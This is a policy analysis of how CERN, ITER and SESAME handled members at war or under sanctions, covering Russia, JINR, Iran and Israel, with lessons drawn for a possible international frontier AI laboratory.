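| Vote | For ending the agreement | Other states | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus, December 2023 | 17 | 6 abstained | 16 | Both agreements ended |
| JINR, March 2024 | Not reported | Germany abstained | 16 | Motion failed |
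| JINR, June 2024 | 13 | 10, most of them abstaining | 16 | Agreement continued |

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against when the rule counts all Member States. The motion of December 2023 passed with one vote to spare, so two more abstentions would have defeated it. The Council could then have tried again on Russia in March, but by then it would have missed the deadline for Belarus.

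By June 2024 the number of states not voting for termination had risen from six to ten, so at least four states that had voted to cut off Russia were unwilling to cut off JINR. Hungary was the only country that clearly opposed the motion, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. If both reports are right, the other nine states kept the agreement in force without clearly opposing its termination.

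T-invariant reports that Germany's abstention was decisive in March. Germany may have had a practical reason to treat JINR differently from Russia's national institutes. Seryakov recalled that Germany ended its collaborations with Russia soon after the invasion, including at FAIR, an accelerator under construction in Darmstadt, but began renegotiating contracts with Dubna later that year because FAIR's design relied on magnets made there. This is one physicist's account, and nobody has reported how Germany voted in June.

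CERN's Convention doesn't clearly require a two-thirds majority to end an agreement. Article VIII requires that majority for a decision to cooperate with other organisations and institutions, but doesn't mention a decision to stop. Under Article V, anything the Convention doesn't specify needs only a simple majority of the states represented and voting. On that reading, the motion against JINR would have passed even if all ten other states had voted against it.

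The Council evidently reads Article VIII as covering both decisions. Its June 2022 document on ending the Russian agreement cites the article, and the cover sheet gives the required majority as two-thirds of all Member States. The document on JINR, also entitled *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), needed only a simple majority, presumably because it announced a review and did not end an agreement.

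The reading is sensible because it stops a narrow majority from undoing what a large one agreed, but combined with automatic renewal it strongly favours the existing arrangement. If the Council had needed 16 votes to continue with JINR, the agreement would have lapsed, because at most ten states could have voted for it. The founders of an AI laboratory would also have to choose between automatic renewal, which protects a partner against passing quarrels, and agreements that lapse unless members renew them, which keep members from being stuck with a partner they no longer trust.

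Ending a cooperation agreement at CERN takes a two-thirds vote of all Member States, the same as expelling a member. The Council needs grounds for an expulsion, but not for ending an agreement.

### What remains of the Dubna route

JINR kept its agreement with CERN, but the restrictions of March 2022 stayed in place. Gianotti (2024), then CERN's Director-General, announced both to staff in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session*. Existing projects can go on, but CERN and JINR can't start new ones, hold joint events or sit on each other's scientific committees. Only JINR scientists who were already involved with CERN can take part, so the group will shrink as people retire or move. A CERN spokesperson described the remaining relations to Swissinfo as symbolic, which slightly understates them, since JINR still had 305 users at CERN at the end of 2024.

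Some physicists had hoped that colleagues from Russia's national institutes could gain a neutral affiliation by joining JINR, the Dubna institute, and return to CERN as employees of an international organisation. CERN's ban on newcomers was one obstacle. Another was Mikhail Kovalchuk, the head of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's largest nuclear research centre. Kovalchuk, whose brother is a banker and friend of Vladimir Putin, controls many of the institutes that had worked with CERN, including the one near Serpukhov where the Soviet collaboration began. Several scientists told T-invariant that he had forbidden his employees to take a JINR affiliation.

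According to Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, Kovalchuk called the return of Russian specialists from CERN "a gift for us" in March 2024, and in November he described the Dubna route as a Western scheme that Russia refused to accept. A physicist who leads a group at ATLAS blamed him for the weakness of the agreement that JINR was left with. This probably understates CERN's responsibility, since its Council had imposed the restrictions two years earlier and left them in place. Kovalchuk's ban did mean that relaxing the restrictions would have helped fewer people.

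An international institute can thus keep researchers from two countries in contact only if both governments allow it. If Chinese and American AI researchers were to work together through a neutral third body, either government could stop its own researchers from joining without leaving the body or breaking any agreement.

The agreement with JINR should now run until January 2030, and CERN would have to give notice by July 2029 to prevent another renewal. Neither Russia nor JINR was on the published agenda of the Council's June 2026 session. In August 2026 Kovalchuk said that Russian scientists had recovered all their competencies in large research facilities, according to Sputnik's *Russia Makes Full Comeback in Megascience* (2026). His claim is weak evidence because he made it to a state news outlet about a policy he had championed. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist from Dubna who works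 at the German accelerator laboratory DESY, said in 2024 that young physicists could find experiments in Russia but that these were less interesting than the LHC.

### The case for the break

Supporters of the break argue that CERN was cooperating with institutions that had taken a side in the war. Some Russian institutes had publicly endorsed the invasion, and a Ukrainian scientist quoted by The Geneva Observer said that continued cooperation would make Russia's crimes look legitimate. Hundreds of Russians who worked with CERN had signed a letter against the war, but the supporters' argument concerns their employers, which belonged to the Russian state.

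Military links strengthen the case against exempting JINR. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS who works for the French research agency CNRS, told Physics Today that the question was whether to cooperate with institutes that support the war and do military and dual-use work. She wanted CERN to cut off JINR too. She counted at least 78 Russian partners of JINR that the United States, the European Union or other governments had sanctioned for obtaining or trying to obtain items for the Russian military. Russia supplies nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees. The CERN Council noted in 2022 that JINR had close ties to the Russian government.

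Putin made JINR harder to defend when he visited Dubna on 13 June 2024, a week before the vote, for a meeting that covered technology and national security. JINR's Scientific Council later cited the visit as evidence that Russia, the host country, supported the institute. Hryn'ova circulated quotations from the meeting among CERN's physicists as evidence that JINR served the military. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, said that JINR deserved a boycott if Putin was discussing the war effort with its scientists.

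Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine at CERN and represented it at JINR until 2022, told *The Times* that the institute gave Russian spies a way into CERN, and told Swissinfo that some of the research in Dubna had military uses. CERN replied in general terms that it does only peaceful research. CERN publishes its results, so a spy would learn little from its physics, and none of the reports describes an actual case of espionage. The charge that JINR has partners with military customers is better documented, but having such a partner does not make the joint work military, and CERN's Convention bans only CERN's own involvement in military research.

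The Ukrainian side has gained new arguments since then. On 28 September 2026 Russia attacked the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine in Kyiv. LB.ua's *Відправити в бан. Як змусити російську науку платити за війну* (2026) reports that a drone hit the academy's headquarters and killed two employees. The next day the academy asked scientists abroad not to resume institutional ties with Russian research while the war continued. Six European research organisations with a total of 135,000 employees condemned the attack in a joint statement, according to CNRS's *The G6 Condemns the Attacks on the National Academy of Sciences* (2026). A vote by 16 governments to restore Russia's agreement now seems very unlikely.

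### The case for keeping ties

The main opposition came from the Science4Peace Forum, which Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist, founded with colleagues in spring 2022. In a May 2022 petition, the forum called the sanctions on scientists counterproductive. It argued that they put no pressure on the Russian government, would not bring a ceasefire, and often hurt people who had taken risks by publicly condemning the war. Glazov added that young Russians cut off from CERN might turn to China or to work that supports Russia's military aims.

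Kovalchuk's satisfaction supports the first of these claims, since it is difficult to see how the break put pressure on Russia when one of its most powerful science officials called the result a gift. But in March 2022 the Council had described its measures as an expression of solidarity with Ukraine and of its commitment to science for peace, not mainly as a way to put pressure on Russia. Someone who thinks CERN should not work with an aggressor's institutions can still support the break even if it had no effect on Russia.

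The harm to individuals is a stronger objection, and CERN's own policies partly support it. CERN would not have needed to find jobs for scientists or extend students' access to data if the break had not harmed them. It could have reduced the harm further by admitting students or by letting individuals take part without an institute. T-invariant's sources say that physicists asked CERN to admit students and that its management did not agree.

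Supporters and opponents also disagree about the Cold War precedent. Jung and other critics think CERN abandoned its historic role of working across borders. Sher replies that the war in Ukraine is "a hot war" and that cooperation will resume when it ends. But CERN extended its cooperation with the Soviet Union during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, which was also a hot war.

Critics who accuse CERN of double standards told The Geneva Observer that it took no measures over Afghanistan, or against American allies after the war in Iraq. CERN's only earlier sanctions, against Yugoslavia in 1992, followed a UN Security Council resolution. No such resolution was possible against Russia, which has a veto on the Council.

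The Council does not seem to have answered the charge publicly. One member dismissed the wider idea that science should stay out of politics as "a red herring" and asked whether Oppenheimer had been unconcerned by politics, but that doesn't explain why CERN acted in one war and not in others. The best available answer is in the resolution of 8 March 2022. Russia had attacked an Associate Member State, and every Member State had condemned the invasion at the United Nations. Neither was true of the war in Iraq, which divided CERN's members. Afghanistan had no comparable connection with CERN.

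These differences explain the decision better than they justify it. The Council also said that aggression by one country against another runs against CERN's values, a principle that applies even when the invaded country has nothing to do with CERN. The critics are therefore right that CERN has applied it selectively. The decision on Russia may still have been right, since CERN's mistake might have been doing nothing in 1979. But the selectivity suggests that a state's treatment at CERN depends heavily on how many of its opponents sit on the Council.

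In February 2024, Science4Peace asked whether countries such as China would still trust organisations like CERN, or put money and people into projects "where they risk [being] excluded at some stage". So far there is little sign that they have lost interest. In March 2024, three months after the vote, the head of China's main particle physics institute presented plans to the Council for a large Chinese collider and for international collaboration on it. Brazil became an Associate Member State that month, and the Council admitted Estonia as a full member. China still had 472 users at CERN at the end of 2024.

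It may be too early to tell, and taking part in CERN's experiments costs fairly little. A country that loses access after ten years has still trained its physicists. A share in a frontier AI laboratory would cost far more. China would have good reason to ask for a veto over its own removal before it invested, and the United States would have equally good reason to refuse.

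## ITER, the fusion project that cannot expel Russia

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building near Marseille in southern France. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold hydrogen fuel at about 150 million degrees. It is meant to show that fusion could work as a source of energy. The United States, China and Russia pay equal shares of the reactor and sit on its governing council, whereas CERN and the Soviet Union only exchanged people and equipment. Russia has kept its seat throughout the war in Ukraine, although CERN ended its agreement with Russia in 2024.

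The project dates from November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva and called for wide cooperation on fusion. According to ITER (2025), this was the last item in a long joint statement, and one of the few that governments carried out. ITER's founders bound themselves much more tightly than the participants in an earlier attempt, INTOR, which had grown out of talks between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev in 1973. INTOR's teams met a few times a year in Vienna and never produced an actual design.

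### Seven members and no way to remove one

The seven members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris, and it entered into force on 24 October 2007. The EU takes part through Euratom, its nuclear energy community. The members must agree unanimously on the Director-General, the total budget, changes to cost sharing, new members, and cooperation with outsiders. Russia can therefore veto any of these decisions, whereas it never had a vote at CERN. On most other questions the members try to reach consensus, and if they fail they vote, with more weight for those who contribute more.

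The ITER agreement has no clause for expelling or suspending a member. Adding one would take an amendment, which the Council must recommend unanimously and every member must ratify, so Russia could block it. Ending the agreement also requires every member's consent. Members in a dispute can consult each other or ask the Council's chair to mediate, but they can go to arbitration only if both sides agree.

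General treaty law lets the other parties end a treaty with one that has seriously breached it, but only if they all agree. At ITER, those parties include China and India, and invading Ukraine doesn't obviously breach an agreement about fusion research. CERN's Council needed 16 votes to end its agreement with Russia, but no number of votes would be enough to expel Russia from ITER.

Any member except Euratom, the host, has been free to give notice of withdrawal since October 2017, ten years after the agreement took effect. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction and, if the reactor is already operating, its share of the cost of dismantling it. Anatoly Krasilnikov, who runs Russia's ITER agency, said in TASS's *Nobody can expel Russia from ITER, expert clarifies* that leaving would be "silly" because a departing member would have to supply all its parts and then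 help pay to turn the site back into a lawn. He overstated the second obligation, which doesn't apply to a member that leaves during construction, but the first is probably enough to deter most governments.

The same terms also prevent the other six members from all withdrawing and starting again without Russia. Euratom cannot withdraw, and the other five would still owe money for the machine after they left.

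### What Russia supplies

The members provide about nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings, according to ITER. Europe is responsible for 45.6% of the construction cost and each other member for 9.1%. Each member has an agency that places orders with its own industry. Every member gets all the scientific results and intellectual property, whatever its share of the cost. The aim is for each to learn enough to build a fusion power plant later.

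Russia is responsible for 25 of the reactor's systems, according to TASS's *Russia remains integral to ITER project*. The table lists the main parts that Russian institutes and companies make or have helped to make.

| Russian contribution | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Poloidal field coil 1, a magnet about ten metres wide | Helps hold the plasma (the superheated fuel) in place from the top of the machine |
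| Superconducting material and cable | Goes into the large magnets around the chamber |
| Central assemblies of the divertor | Take the most intense heat from the plasma |
| 40% of the first wall panels | Line the inside of the chamber |
| Gyrotrons | Heat the plasma with microwaves |
| Switches, busbars and resistors | Power the magnets and safely drain their energy |
| Upper ports of the vacuum vessel | Give access to the chamber for instruments and other equipment |
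| Diagnostics and test rigs | Measure the plasma and check equipment before installation |

If the other members stopped accepting Russian deliveries, they would first have to find the money to replace them. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), puts the construction cost at €18–22 billion. Leonardo Biagioni, an official at Fusion for Energy, the EU's ITER agency, gave a total budget of €35–40 billion in Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022). On these figures, Russia's share is worth between €1.6 billion and €3.6 billion. Russia has already delivered part of that, but even the lower figure is about thirty times the 50 million francs of equipment that CERN had to replace.

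Another member would then have to take over the work. The Council can move a component from one member to another only with the consent of the members concerned, so Russia could object to giving up its parts. If it consented, the new manufacturer would have to learn to make the parts and prove that they met the specifications. Assembly could continue for a while, but the reactor could not run as designed without its divertor or a large part of its inner wall.

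Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, told a Russian government congress in St Petersburg in December 2026 that if the Russian deliveries did not arrive, "we will stop", according to Vek's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). His point that nobody else supplies these parts reflects how the members divided the work, and others might still be able to make them. Russia makes 40% of the first wall panels, so other members presumably know how to make the rest. Leonid Khimchenko, Krasilnikov's deputy, conceded in TASS's *West unable to exclude Russia from ITER project* that replacing Russia might be possible, though very difficult.

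The other members could probably replace Russia over several years and at great expense. Their dependence on Russia should also shrink as the remaining parts arrive, which would weaken the practical obstacle to removing it but not the legal one.

### Trouble with travel, shipping and payments

Sanctions first disrupted ITER in 2014. The Council was due to meet in St Petersburg that June, but American sanctions on Russia made it hard for the US delegates to travel there, so all seven delegations agreed to meet in France instead. According to Physics World's *US sanctions on Russia hit ITER council*, the Russian organisers were disappointed but accepted that the Council could not meet without the United States. Osamu Motojima, then Director-General, had just warned the members that the project "should remain neutral".

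After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments made exceptions for ITER. EU sanctions already had a specific exemption for it. The United States decided in June 2022 to wind down its research ties with Russian state institutions, but kept those that binding international agreements required. A White House spokesperson explained to Ambrose, a science policy writer for the American Institute of Physics, that "there is no provision for expulsion of a member state".

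Despite the exemption, ITER had trouble transporting parts from Russia. The large Russian magnet was supposed to leave St Petersburg in May 2022, but European ports had closed to Russian vessels and it did not sail until November. Electrical equipment came overland, some of it weeks late. Biagioni expected the transport restrictions to delay the whole project, while an ITER spokesman said they had "remarkably little effect". The spokesman was apparently right about the magnet, because ITER did not plan to install it for several years.

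Russia also owes ITER annual cash payments. In late 2022 the European Court of Auditors warned that Russia's involvement could lead to delays and higher costs. According to Science|Business, Fusion for Energy replied that it understood Russia would do its utmost to provide both the money and the parts, but that it could not estimate the effect on the project. Cash is about a tenth of what members contribute, so a missing payment would usually do less harm than a missing component.

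European fusion researchers treated Russia differently where ITER's agreement did not bind them. EUROfusion, the consortium that runs much of Europe's fusion research, condemned the invasion and applied sanctions to Russian and Belarusian organisations. It works on the same subject as ITER with many of the same people, which suggests that ITER's agreement did more to protect Russia than any general belief that fusion should stay out of politics.

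### Closer ties in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Teodorescu Måwe (2025), a Swedish member of the European Parliament, called Russia's full membership of ITER "deeply problematic" but accepted that removing Russia would endanger the project. According to the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, three members of the centre-right group asked what the European Commission would do about Russia's membership, since the Commission's plan to end dependence on Russian energy did not cover fusion. Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, confirmed in July that the EU could not exclude Russia. According to a summary on Ground News (2025), he also said that Russia's influence was "minimised".

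This assurance fits badly with what happened in 2026. On 4 June ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, signed a cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in St Petersburg. The agreement covers exchanging scientific information, conducting joint research, training young scientists and jointly supervising doctoral students (ITER, 2026). Mikhail Kovalchuk, the official who had called the return of Russian specialists from CERN a gift, signed for the institute. During the same visit Barabaschi spoke on a panel that Kovalchuk moderated, and the institute gave him an honorary doctorate.

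Three weeks later, representatives of all seven members, including Russia and the United States, met in France for the 38th ITER Council. According to ITER (2026), they welcomed the progress of construction and pledged continued support. In July a delegation from the Kurchatov Institute came to discuss joint work on plasma disruptions, which are sudden losses of control that can damage a tokamak. The Russian science minister, Valery Falkov, arrived the next day with a party of 20 that included the director of JINR, the institute in Dubna. Falkov called the project "a unique space of trust", according to ITER (2026).

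In December Kovalchuk announced that the two sides had agreed that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management, according to Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026). Under the 2006 agreement, though, the Council appoints senior staff on the Director-General's proposal, by weighted vote if it cannot reach consensus, so the other members could probably block appointments they disliked.

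The Commission's answer that Russia cannot be excluded explains why Russia still sits on the Council, but not the new ties. The Director-General has a duty to promote collaboration with the members' fusion programmes, but ITER's agreement did not require a new contract with this particular institute.

### The Ukrainian criticism

In *The unpeaceful atom*, Lapenko (2026), an energy analyst at the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, calls ITER a "sanctions exception" that serves the aggressor. She argues that Russian institutes gain knowledge from ITER, some of it with military uses, about superconductors, very low temperatures and materials that withstand extreme heat and radiation. Some of these institutes also do defence work. ITER and its staff have legal immunities in members' territory, which she thinks makes sanctions harder to police.

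Parts of Lapenko's argument are well supported. RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier* reports that Rosatom, the state corporation that manages Russia's contribution, helps make both nuclear and conventional weapons. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, described a domestic superconductor industry as the country's greatest benefit from ITER. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* mentions a plant in Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductors a year. But ITER's founders wanted every member to gain industrial skills, and hospital scanners need superconductors too. Lapenko does not identify a weapon that has benefited from the project.

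ITER's agreement offers some protection against misuse. Members may use the material, equipment and technology they receive through the project only for peaceful purposes, and any member may withhold items that its own export laws restrict. But the agreement provides for no inspections, so a member that suspected Russia of breaking the rule could do little more than ask for consultations. Russia is also entitled to the same information as every other member, so the safeguards control equipment better than knowledge.

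Barabaschi responded to such criticism in an interview with TASS, saying that cooperation among the seven members is "in the DNA" of the project and that its policy towards Russia has not changed. Russian officials point to the lack of an expulsion clause and to the parts that only Russia is making. Defenders can also fairly say that Russia brings knowledge to ITER, since physicists at the Kurchatov Institute built the first tokamak in 1954. These are good reasons to think ITER would suffer without Russia, but they don't answer the charge about weapons work.

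Lapenko accepts that CERN and ITER differ legally, but considers political will the main constraint. That seems wrong for expulsion, because CERN could give notice under its contract with Russia and ITER's members have no equivalent option. The argument is more convincing for smaller steps, such as the DiXi Group's recommendations for talks between governments on restricting Russia's role and audits of deliveries that involve sanctioned organisations. The members could start such talks without changing the agreement, although Russia could veto any decision to waive ITER's immunities.

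### How Britain left

ITER did lose one important participant, Britain, because of Brexit rather than the war. Britain had never been one of the seven members but took part through Euratom, which it left in 2020. British companies could no longer bid for ITER contracts. In September 2023 the government decided not to rejoin Euratom and instead promised up to £650 million for fusion at home, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

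The years of exclusion largely caused that decision. Nick Walkden of the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, said many valuable contracts had been awarded in the meantime, and that the decision "might have been very different" if British firms had still been able to compete. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero*, the government also cited the lasting effect of the time its researchers and businesses were excluded. ITER coped fairly easily because it had already placed most of its component contracts.

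Britain could still seek a cooperation agreement like those of Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan, but the Council would have to approve it unanimously, so Russia, which the other members cannot expel, could block it. Switzerland, which also lost access after 2020, had an easier way back through a deal with the EU. It rejoined on 1 January 2026 as part of the European share.

ITER's rules protect its seven members much better than the countries that take part through one of them. If the EU joined an AI laboratory as a single member, a country that left the EU could lose its access to the laboratory's models even though nobody there had voted against it.

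### The price of a permanent seat

ITER is late and expensive. Under its 2016 schedule, it was to begin operating in 2025 and reach full fusion power by 2035. EPRS now says it should be ready by 2039 to run on deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen it will use as fuel. The estimated American contribution rose from $1.1 billion to $3.9 billion by 2014. According to a European Parliament resolution, Fusion for Energy estimated the cost of its deliveries at €18.3 billion in 2021 values.

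Russia's membership explains little of this. The known causes include slow manufacturing, the pandemic, faulty welding on the vacuum vessel and corroded cooling pipes. ITER drew up a new schedule after missing the old one and, encouragingly, has kept to it since 2024. By November 2025 workers had installed three of the nine sections of the vacuum vessel.

The decision-making probably explains more. Seven governments commission parts that must fit together, and they have to agree on any large change of plan. Biagioni complained that political crises affected how quickly the members could make decisions. An expulsion clause alone would not solve this problem. The lack of one may even help make the system possible, because members don't have to fear paying for a machine abroad and then being voted out.

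Rules against leaving also cannot force a member to pay on time. The US Senate tried to pull the country out in 2014 and 2015, before the agreement allowed anyone to withdraw. The attempts failed, but by then the United States was providing about $200 million a year instead of the $350 million it had planned, which pushed spending into later years and raised the total cost.

Russia's veto may matter most in the 2030s. The agreement runs until October 2042. Unless France accepts a shorter period, the members must spend the last five years shutting the reactor down, so shutdown would begin in 2037, two years before the reactor is due to be ready for its main fuel. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but they must decide unanimously by October 2036, so Russia could refuse or ask for something in return for its consent. Even the longest extension would probably be too short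 for the twenty years of experiments ITER plans.

An AI laboratory modeled on ITER would give China the protection from removal that it could not get at CERN. It would also give every member a veto over the budget, and a member would keep its equal right to the results even if it went to war with a country the others support. Delays of several years are bad for a fusion reactor, but they would make a frontier AI laboratory pointless, because its models would be obsolete before they were finished. Export controls would also cause more trouble than they do at ITER, where each member makes its own parts, because the United States restricts China's access to the chips an AI laboratory needs.

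ITER's members have also had little to fight over so far, since fusion is still decades from supplying much electricity. Andersen (2026), in *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*, expects Russia's place to become a much larger issue if the research leads to a working source of energy. In an early sign of this, Jørgensen said on a visit to the site in September 2026 that the EU wanted to be the first in the world to commercialise fusion, according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*. Frontier AI already has commercial and military value, so the members of a shared laboratory would compete over its results from the start.

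## SESAME, a laboratory for Middle Eastern rivals modelled on CERN

SESAME, a laboratory near Amman, Jordan, has the Middle East's first synchrotron. Electrons circling in a synchrotron give off intense X-rays and infrared light, which scientists use to study anything from batteries to ancient teeth. SESAME's eight members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Turkey and Palestine (through the Palestinian Authority). When the laboratory opened in 2017, Iran did not recognise Israel, and Turkey and Cyprus had no diplomatic relations, as Middle East Eye noted. Israel and Iran have gone to war twice since June 2025, and both are still members. ITER's members have quarrelled over Ukraine, but none has attacked another.

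### How physicists from CERN helped to found it

*SESAME* (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025) traces the idea partly to a conversation in CERN's cafeteria between two theorists, Sergio Fubini from Italy and Eliezer Rabinovici from Israel. They wondered whether a model that had brought former enemies together in Europe could work in the Middle East. In 1995 Egyptian and Israeli officials met in the Red Sea resort of Dahab and endorsed Arab-Israeli cooperation in science. The group had no machine until 1997, when the accelerator physicists Herman Winick and Gustav-Adolf Voss suggested reusing parts of BESSY I, a synchrotron in Berlin that was about to close.

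Herwig Schopper, the former head of CERN, took the plan to UNESCO, which had also sponsored CERN's creation. In 1999 governments set up an interim council "along identical lines to CERN" (CERN Courier, 2002). Seven of them offered 12 sites between them. *SESAME* (Rungius, Flink and Riedel, 2022) reports that Jordan looked the most promising because it would let in scientists from every country. Schopper couldn't get a meeting with the Jordanian government until a former student invited him to a dinner that a prince also attended. The king then agreed to host the laboratory.

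Germany gave away the old Berlin machine on condition that somebody else paid about $600,000 to dismantle and ship it, and UNESCO's director-general found two-thirds of the money. SESAME formally came into existence in April 2004. Later that year, its planners decided to build a new, more powerful main ring instead of rebuilding the Berlin machine, and to use the Berlin parts only to feed electrons into it. Jordan's king opened the laboratory on 16 May 2017, and the first users arrived in July 2018.

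### Rules from CERN without CERN's money

SESAME's Statutes (in English and Japanese in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *中東における実験科学及び応用のための放射光国際センター(SESAME)規定*) closely follow CERN's rules. The laboratory may not do secret research, military or otherwise, and it must eventually publish its results or make them available. Each member has one vote in the Council, regardless of how much it pays, as does UNESCO's representative. Observers, including the United States, China, Russia, the EU and CERN, cannot vote.

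The Statutes protect members from expulsion better than CERN's Convention does. A member that fails to meet its obligations can be expelled only if all the others agree, whereas CERN requires only a two-thirds majority. Cyprus alone could therefore block Israel's expulsion. But three-quarters of the members can amend the Statutes, so Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey could in theory relax the unanimity rule over the objections of Israel and Cyprus, though there is no sign that they have tried.

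Since 2012 any member of SESAME has been free to give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year, without the heavy debts that ITER's agreement imposes. Israel and Iran have therefore stayed by choice, or at least because neither has found a reason to leave, so their membership is better evidence for the model than Russia's membership of ITER.

SESAME was modelled on CERN but lacked its rich members. The table uses figures from Rungius and colleagues, and the payment record is what they found when they studied the laboratory in 2018 and 2019.

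| Member | Share due in 2018 | Payment of annual shares | Extra $5 million pledged in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | $913,000 | Generally paid | Paid |
| Turkey | $913,000 | Generally paid | Paid |
| Iran | $913,000 | In arrears; sanctions blocked transfers | Unpaid |
| Pakistan | $913,000 | In arrears | No pledge |
| Jordan | About $520,000 | Generally paid | Paid |
| Cyprus | About $520,000 | Generally paid | No pledge |
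| Egypt | About $520,000 | In arrears | No pledge |
| Palestine | About $50,000 | In arrears | No pledge |

The eight shares add up to about $5.3 million. The four members that generally paid owed about $2.9 million of this, and the laboratory's running costs that year were about $3 million. SESAME seems to have run largely on those four members' payments, almost a third of which came from Israel. Electricity alone cost about $1 million a year, and in 2018 the laboratory had to stop running for weeks because of the expense.

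The Council can do little about unpaid contributions. A member loses its vote when it owes more than a year's contribution, and under the Statutes, four years without payment counts as resignation, unless the Council accepts that the cause was beyond the member's control. Bahrain, a founding member, had paid nothing since 2005, but its membership did not end until April 2017. Rungius and colleagues point out that excluding a debtor means giving up a possible source of income.

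Outsiders made up much of the difference. The EU contributed €17–18 million over about 15 years. CERN spent €5 million of this on magnets for the main ring, and another part paid for a solar power plant that has met the laboratory's electricity needs since 2019. Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Italy supplied most of the parts for the beamlines, the stations around the ring where scientists do their experiments. SESAME's members paid $15 million of the $20 million they had pledged towards the machine, whereas Taiwan and South Korea were each ready to spend about $100 million on a synchrotron of their own.

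European governments had copied CERN earlier with far less trouble. Five countries founded the European Southern Observatory in 1962 to build telescopes in the southern hemisphere, and ten founded the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in 1974. All the founders already belonged to CERN except Israel, which helped found the biology laboratory. They were prosperous and at peace with one another, their scientists could travel freely between them, and their officials knew from CERN how to share the cost of a laboratory. Both organisations show that CERN's rules work for other sciences, but they provide little evidence of whether those rules would work between rivals.

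### Killings, sanctions and closed roads

In January 2010 the Iranian physicist Masoud Alimohammadi attended a SESAME Council meeting in Jordan. Several days later a motorcycle bomb killed him outside his home in Tehran. Majid Shahriari, another Iranian scientist involved in SESAME, died in an attack in November. Iran blamed Israel, which also sat on the council, for both killings. The attacks probably had more to do with Iran's nuclear programme than with SESAME.

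Between the two killings, Israeli commandos killed nine Turkish activists on a ship trying to break the blockade of Gaza. Khaled Toukan, now SESAME's director, called this "a very tense moment" too. The Council nevertheless held its next meeting six months after the first killing, and Iran, Israel and Turkey all remained members.

Sanctions did more lasting damage to Iran's role than the killings. Iran was willing to pay its dues and its 2012 pledge, according to Rungius and colleagues, but could not transfer the money. The pledge was still unpaid in September 2025. Governments outside SESAME imposed the sanctions, and its Council had no power over them. An AI laboratory that collected contributions in dollars or bought American chips would face the same problem if the United States, even as a non-member, sanctioned one of its members.

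Lausi and colleagues reported in 2025 that Pakistan was inclined to leave, but its reasons may be more ordinary. In a 2024 letter to The Express Tribune, *Scientific cooperation*, a reader complained that Pakistan was not paying its fees, which is weak evidence but fits the earlier arrears. Israel's membership doesn't seem to be the cause. Kamal Araj, Jordan's delegate to the Council, said in Times Higher Education's *Open, SESAME* that the lack of ties with Israel had not dampened Pakistani or Iranian enthusiasm. But he also said that other governments in the region always gave Israel's membership as a "pretext" for not joining. SESAME's members are therefore the states that were already willing to join a body that included Israel.

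Scientists from member states can't always get to the laboratory. For Palestinians, checkpoints and road closures can make even a commute within the West Bank take days. Israelis can find it harder to reach SESAME, a short distance across the border, than to fly to a synchrotron in Europe. DW also reports that some Palestinian universities rely on equipment from the 1950s, which makes it hard to write a competitive proposal.

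Semën Gorfman, a materials scientist at Tel Aviv University, had planned his fourth visit to SESAME for 8 October 2023. He cancelled it after Hamas attacked Israel the day before. In Horizons' *Can research bring peace to the Middle East* (2024), he said he doubted he could persuade his students to go, but that he would return one day himself. The magazine also approached nine scientists from Palestine, Iran and Egypt, and none would speak publicly.

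### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel and Iran fought for 12 days in June 2025. According to Physics World, the Weizmann Institute and Ben Gurion University in Israel were hit during that war, and Iranian universities and the Pasteur Institute of Iran have also come under attack. On 26 September 2025, the science committee of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim-majority states, became an observer at SESAME, according to APP's *UNESCO grants OIC-COMSTECH as observer at SESAME* (2025).

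In early 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The war had lasted three months, including a ceasefire, when Al-Monitor published *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) on 4 June. The fighting spread to other SESAME members. On 18 March foreign ministers met in Riyadh to discuss Iranian attacks on several countries, including Jordan and Turkey. Al Defaiya's *Ministerial Consultative Meeting of GCC, Arab, Islamic Countries Condemns Iranian Attacks* (2026) lists the ministers of Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan and Turkey among the participants. Iran had thus attacked SESAME's host, Jordan, and at least two other members, and half of SESAME's members had joined in condemning the attacks.

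SESAME's Council met on 19 and 20 May 2026 at ESRF, the European synchrotron in Grenoble, France. ESRF's report of the meeting (2026) still listed Iran, Israel and Pakistan as members. The meeting shows that SESAME was functioning, but the report did not name the delegations that attended, so Israelis and Iranians may not have sat in the same room. The war may not be why the Council met in France, since it had also met in Paris in 2018. On 7 June Iran fired missiles at Israel for the first time since the ceasefire, according to Jordan Times' *Israel reports incoming Iranian missiles in first since Mideast war ceasefire* (2026).

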